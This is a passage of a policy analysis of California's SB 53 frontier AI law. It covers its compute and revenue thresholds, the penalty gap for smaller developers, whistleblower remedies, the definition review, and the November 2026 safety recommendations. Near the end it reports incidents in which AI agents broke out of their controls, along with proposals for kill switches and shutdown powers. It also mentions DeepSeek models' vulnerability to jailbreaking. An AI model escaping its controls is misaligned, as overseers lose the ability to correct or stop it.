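The rules on false statements and whistleblowers apply from the first day of a training run, because that is when a person becomes a frontier developer. The start of the incident-reporting duty is less clear. That duty covers incidents involving the developer's "frontier models", and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If something goes wrong when a run has reached only 4 × 10^25, the developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet, and the Act encourages but does not require reports about other foundation models. The state could reply that the Act's definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and so already treats the planned model as one.

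A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. A smaller developer could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, use it solely for its own research and publish nothing about it, so the public might not know that the model existed. The Act also does not require the developer to notify the state that it has become a frontier developer. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, since the definition of such an incident covers models in internal use. A large developer in the same position would have to publish a framework covering internal use and send the state its risk summaries.

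### Penalties and the enforcement gap

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Large frontier developers face it if they do not publish or file a document that the Act requires, break the ban on false statements, leave an incident unreported or depart from their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

A smaller developer can commit the first three of those violations, but the penalty section does not mention smaller developers. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) and Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* both describe the penalties as applying to large frontier developers. Unlike SB 1047, the Act also gives the Attorney General no express power to seek an injunction against a smaller developer.

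The gap may be a drafting accident. In the July 2025 text, a penalty for "large developers" covered everyone the bill regulated. The September amendments added a second class of developers but did not extend the penalty to them. The committee's list of amendments includes the cut in the maximum penalty but not this gap, so the Legislature's intention is unclear.

The main legal threat to a smaller developer is a lawsuit from its own staff. Suppose a developer fires its head of biological-risk testing shortly after she tells the Attorney General that the company concealed an incident. If she sues under Labor Code section 1107.1, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can grant an injunction while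 the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

Lawyers disagree about whether covered employees can seek damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says they can, while Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts litigation because the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages. Section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and fees, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so a claim for damages would probably have to rely on one of those laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's Labor Commissioner can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating whistleblower protections. For a company with $200 million in annual revenue,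 the maximum fine is 0.005 percent of a year's revenue.

Private parties can sue under the Act only over its whistleblower rules, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. They therefore cannot use the Act to force a smaller developer to publish a missing transparency report. The Act preserves remedies under existing law, so a person injured by a model could still bring whatever claim that law allows.

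### A developer that crosses the revenue line

A hypothetical laboratory with no affiliates earns less than $200 million in 2026 and $200 million in 2027. In March 2027 it starts training a model that will take 1.5 × 10^26 operations. From that day it must be truthful about catastrophic risk, remove any gag clauses from its safety staff's contracts, and notify those employees of their rights. In August it lets an outside group test the model, which does not count as deployment. In October it starts selling access and publishes a model card containing the seven items. The card does not have to mention catastrophic risk.

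In 2028 the laboratory's revenue reaches $600 million, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. By that day it must have an anonymous reporting channel and a framework that covers the model it released in 2027, which means preparing both during 2028.

The laboratory does not have to add risk summaries to its 2027 model card, because that duty applies only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Its next model would need only the seven basic items if deployed on 30 December 2028, but would also need the four risk summaries if deployed on 2 January 2029.

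Penalties also depend on timing. If the laboratory made a false statement in 2027, the natural reading is that the Attorney General could not later seek a penalty, because the laboratory was not a large frontier developer when it made the statement. But if it discovers a critical safety incident on 20 December 2028, its 15 days to report run out on 4 January 2029. If it has not reported the incident by then, it has missed the deadline as a large frontier developer and could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

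## Whether compute and revenue draw the lines in the right place

SB 53 uses the 10^26 threshold to decide both which developers the law covers and which of their models need a transparency report. The threshold works fairly well for choosing developers, because few organizations can afford a training run that large and those that can are worth watching. It is a poor way to choose models, though, because some of the most capable models released in 2026 took less compute. The revenue threshold is meant to identify well-resourced developers, but it doesn't count money from sources other than sales.

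### Capable models below the compute threshold

Kaplan (2026) confirmed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His fellow Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had announced this the same day. Many of the models used "considerably less" compute, according to the passage that backslashN quotes.

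Almost every duty in the Act concerns a frontier model, so the compute threshold matters even for a company that is clearly a frontier developer. Suppose a large frontier developer releases two models in the same month. One took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The other used newer training methods, took 8 × 10^25 operations and does better on every test. The developer must publish a transparency report, with risk summaries, for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. Its framework does not have to cover the stronger model, and the Act merely encourages it to report incidents involving that model. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk offers little help, because the Act defines that risk by reference to frontier models. The whistleblower rules are the main exception, because they also cover dangers from other foundation models.

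A smaller developer with the same two models would publish seven basic facts about the weaker one.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish wrote that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, and that reliance on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The threshold is probably only part of the explanation, because SB 53 also requires death, injury or catastrophic harm before most kinds of incident become reportable. A lower threshold would therefore not necessarily have required anyone to report an intrusion that injured nobody.

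Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish thought the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so would have more models newly covered. That makes the proposal more credible than the usual corporate proposal to regulate competitors. The European Union already uses a threshold of 10^25, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). But Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers, so it would not cover a small firm that trained an equally capable model.

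### How fast the threshold goes out of date

Better training methods, data and model designs keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations takes this many a year later:

10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds coincided at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. At that price, the compute bill falls from $100 million to about $17 million.

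Other estimates are very different. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that developers may gain 60-fold a year when catching up with a capability someone else has already reached. That figure deserves little weight because, according to the discussion of the post, its results span a wide range and depend heavily on choices that should not matter much. The table shows what each rate implies for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

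| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | About 4.4 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 7 months |

The last column also shows how long efficiency gains would take to cancel out a cut in the threshold to 10^25. At Ho and colleagues' rate, they would cancel out Anthropic's proposal in a little over a year.

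This means that the most capable model a developer can train without entering the law's scope gets better every year, though it doesn't prove that a model just under the threshold is dangerous. Start-ups have the most to gain. They may be able to afford 2 × 10^25 operations but not 10^26, which would leave them outside even the lower tier.

Orrick expects cheaper computing and heavy investment to push more models over the threshold, which would widen the law's reach without anyone deciding to widen it. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out in April 2025 that a compute threshold could cover large models that may turn out to pose few or manageable risks, and miss smaller ones made more worrying by distillation, better algorithms and heavier use of compute after training. Reason Foundation similarly predicts that a fixed threshold will keep flagging older, inefficient models and miss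 equally powerful new ones.

### Why use compute at all

A compute threshold lets developers know early whether the law will apply, and nobody has to settle first which capabilities are dangerous. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the Working Group's draft, defends thresholds as a way to keep policy proportional and narrow. It accepts that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and argues that they should therefore be updated.

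Compute also remains a rough guide to who is ahead at any one time. When two developers have equally good methods, the one with ten times the compute will usually have the better model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods had since become about three times as efficient. If so, matching it would still take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successor would take more.

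The main alternative under discussion in late 2026 was pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared measure for pacing AI development, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a comment from a staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who called loss "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

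Loss has serious problems as a statutory measure, though. As Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. SB 53's compute count does include that stage. A developer can forecast loss before pretraining but can measure it only afterward, and outsiders would need access to the model or would have to trust the developer's number.

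A more promising repair would keep compute as the test for which developers are covered, but stop using it to exempt their other models. Once a company had trained one model above 10^26 operations, the law could require reports on any later model that matched or outperformed it, however much compute the later model used. Someone would have to choose the tests for that comparison, but that is a smaller problem than deciding from scratch which models are dangerous. This repair would still leave out companies that never cross the threshold, and Singer and Phillips-Robins give DeepSeek as an example. Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

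### What revenue measures

The revenue threshold spares young firms some work. A framework takes skilled staff to write and constrains the company afterwards. Reason Foundation complains that large developers must send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter even when nothing has changed, a requirement that would burden a small company more than a large one. Revenue is also convenient for a regulator because companies already calculate it and auditors often check it.

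But even a smaller frontier developer has spent, or plans to spend, at least $100 million on compute for one model, assuming a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. A company with that budget can probably afford to hire a few people to assess catastrophic risk. This argument will weaken if compute gets much cheaper. At ten cents per 10^18 operations, the same training run would cost $10 million, and the lower tier might include university laboratories and fairly small start-ups.

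Revenue is a poor measure of funding, as the start-up with $3 billion from investors and $20 million in sales showed, and a worse measure of danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer because few people pay for it. For open-weight developers, low revenue may even go with higher risk. A company that gives its weights away may earn little from them, which helps keep it in the lower tier, and it cannot take the weights back if it later finds a dangerous capability.

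A spending test would cover the well-funded start-up. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation describes it, has no compute threshold and would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and had at least one model that cost $5 million or more. But lawmakers would have to decide which salaries, chips and data purchases count, and private companies rarely publish those figures. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports a warning from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that using compute costs to flag risky models could cover too much.

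### The veto and the case for a narrow law

The tiers do not answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since revenue, like compute, measures size rather than risk. SB 53 has one risk-based test, which requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Smaller developers need no framework, so that test applies only to developers already selected by two measures of size. The 2026 Claude models make the objection stronger than it was in 2024, although Newsom was worried about small, specialized models and these are general models at the frontier.

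By finding that smaller companies' models may one day call for further legislation, the Legislature openly acknowledged that the present scope is temporary.

Supporters of a narrow law can accept that finding and still want to wait. Reason Foundation argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room to experiment and let the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If nobody yet knows which rules work, a mistake does less harm in a law that covers few companies.

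Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Acting early risks entrenching bad policy and acting late leaves people exposed, so the law gathers evidence first. This is a good argument for light duties but a weaker one for narrow coverage, because the evidence comes mainly from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If many of the most capable models fall below that threshold, the state learns least about the models it most needs to understand. A seven-item report would not fill the gap, since it contains nothing about risk.

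Ziosi and colleagues expect that California's early choice of which companies to cover will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. That seems right, especially since other states have copied the definitions.

### How the definitions can change

Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend whether and how to update them. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, the Department's target is that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers of those models who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers that are "well-resourced".

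All three definitions now misclassify some cases. Some Claude models have advanced the frontier without legally being frontier models. A company that trained one very large model in 2025 and then stopped would remain a frontier developer indefinitely, even after it fell behind. The start-up with $3 billion in the bank is well-resourced by ordinary standards, yet it belongs to the lower tier.

The Department must weigh five matters:

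- thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition as far as the Act's purposes allow;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a person can tell before training or deployment that the definitions will apply;
- how simple it is to decide who and what the law covers;
- whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer.

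A compute threshold is simpler than a test of capability and gives earlier notice, but it is harder to verify because companies usually keep their compute figures secret. The federal criterion could also become important. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal floor for AI legislation. If Congress adopted its own definition, the Department would have to recommend matching it unless that conflicted with the purposes of SB 53.

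As of early December 2026, the Department does not appear to have published its first report, which is not yet due. The report will go to the Legislature, and its recommendations will have no legal effect by themselves because only a new statute can change the definitions.

BCLP's *From veto to victory* presents the annual review as built-in flexibility, and quotes the Working Group's draft on the need for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated". An annual report provides a fairly weak form of that flexibility. SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. If the Legislature acted on the first report on the same schedule, a new threshold would take effect on 1 January 2028. At a sixfold annual gain, a threshold based on evidence from January 2027 would be off by a factor of six when it took effect.

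The Legislature could avoid this by requiring in the statute that the threshold be divided by a fixed number each year. It would then have to choose that number, and the estimates above range from 1.7 to 60. Letting an agency set the threshold would be more flexible, but the Legislature removed a power of that kind from the bill in September 2025.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, and both now use the same compute threshold as California. Before New York's RAISE Act was enacted, Reason Foundation and Bloomberg Government described a bill with spending tests, including one for models that cost more than $100 million in compute. The March 2026 amendments that Maldonado describes brought the act into line with California's law.

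New York's amended law appears to keep both of California's tiers, with the upper one starting at $500 million in revenue. Illinois shares the definition of a frontier developer, but it has a lower tier only if some of its duties apply regardless of revenue. A smaller developer operating in all three states should therefore check each duty separately, even where the definitions are identical.

Matching definitions save companies from having to count compute in three different ways, which addresses Reason Foundation's worry about a patchwork of state laws. But the states also share any error in the definition. If the 10^26 threshold is too high, it is too high in both California and New York, and correcting it in one state would bring back the patchwork until the others followed.

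### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom acted without waiting for the Department's review. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their controls, he signed an order on 18 September 2026 that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. It singled out four ideas for the agency to consider, and these would affect the two tiers unequally.

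The agency had to consider placing independent verification organizations inside laboratories to carry out audits, but only at large frontier developers. It also had to consider independent checks on the documents that frontier AI companies must file, which for a smaller developer would mean little more than confirming a list of languages and uses. The other two ideas would affect smaller developers much more. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, which the order did not limit to large developers. The other was a broader definition of critical safety incidents that would include more cases of lost control. Because every frontier developer must already report these incidents, a broader definition would automatically expand the reporting duty for both tiers.

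The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further. According to the Governor of California, it proposes that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Companies would undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would need verified plans for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

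Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include smaller frontier developers and many firms that have never trained a model with close to 10^26 operations. It might also include companies that only build products on other companies' models, although a bill would presumably define the term more narrowly. The change would be drastic for smaller frontier developers, which now need not assess catastrophic risk at all but would have to meet the state's minimum standards and let outsiders test their models.

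Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, includes one from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI. AVERI agreed with the report that significant investment in AI research and development should make a company a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue. Under that rule, the start-up with $3 billion would move into the upper tier once it spent enough on research and development. The lower tier would keep developers with both modest sales and modest research budgets, which are much closer to what most people would call small companies.

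The cost to those companies depends on choices that the report leaves to the Legislature. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who praised the report, noted that it doesn't settle who pays the verification organizations or who selects them. A fee that is minor for a large developer could be a large expense for a start-up, so requiring developers to pay would bring back the concern about burdens that led to the revenue threshold.

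The proposals are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature from January 2027 on standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown powers. AVERI wanted faster action, through a special session or the Governor's existing authority. Either way, approved organizations would have to carry out the independent testing, and the executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them.
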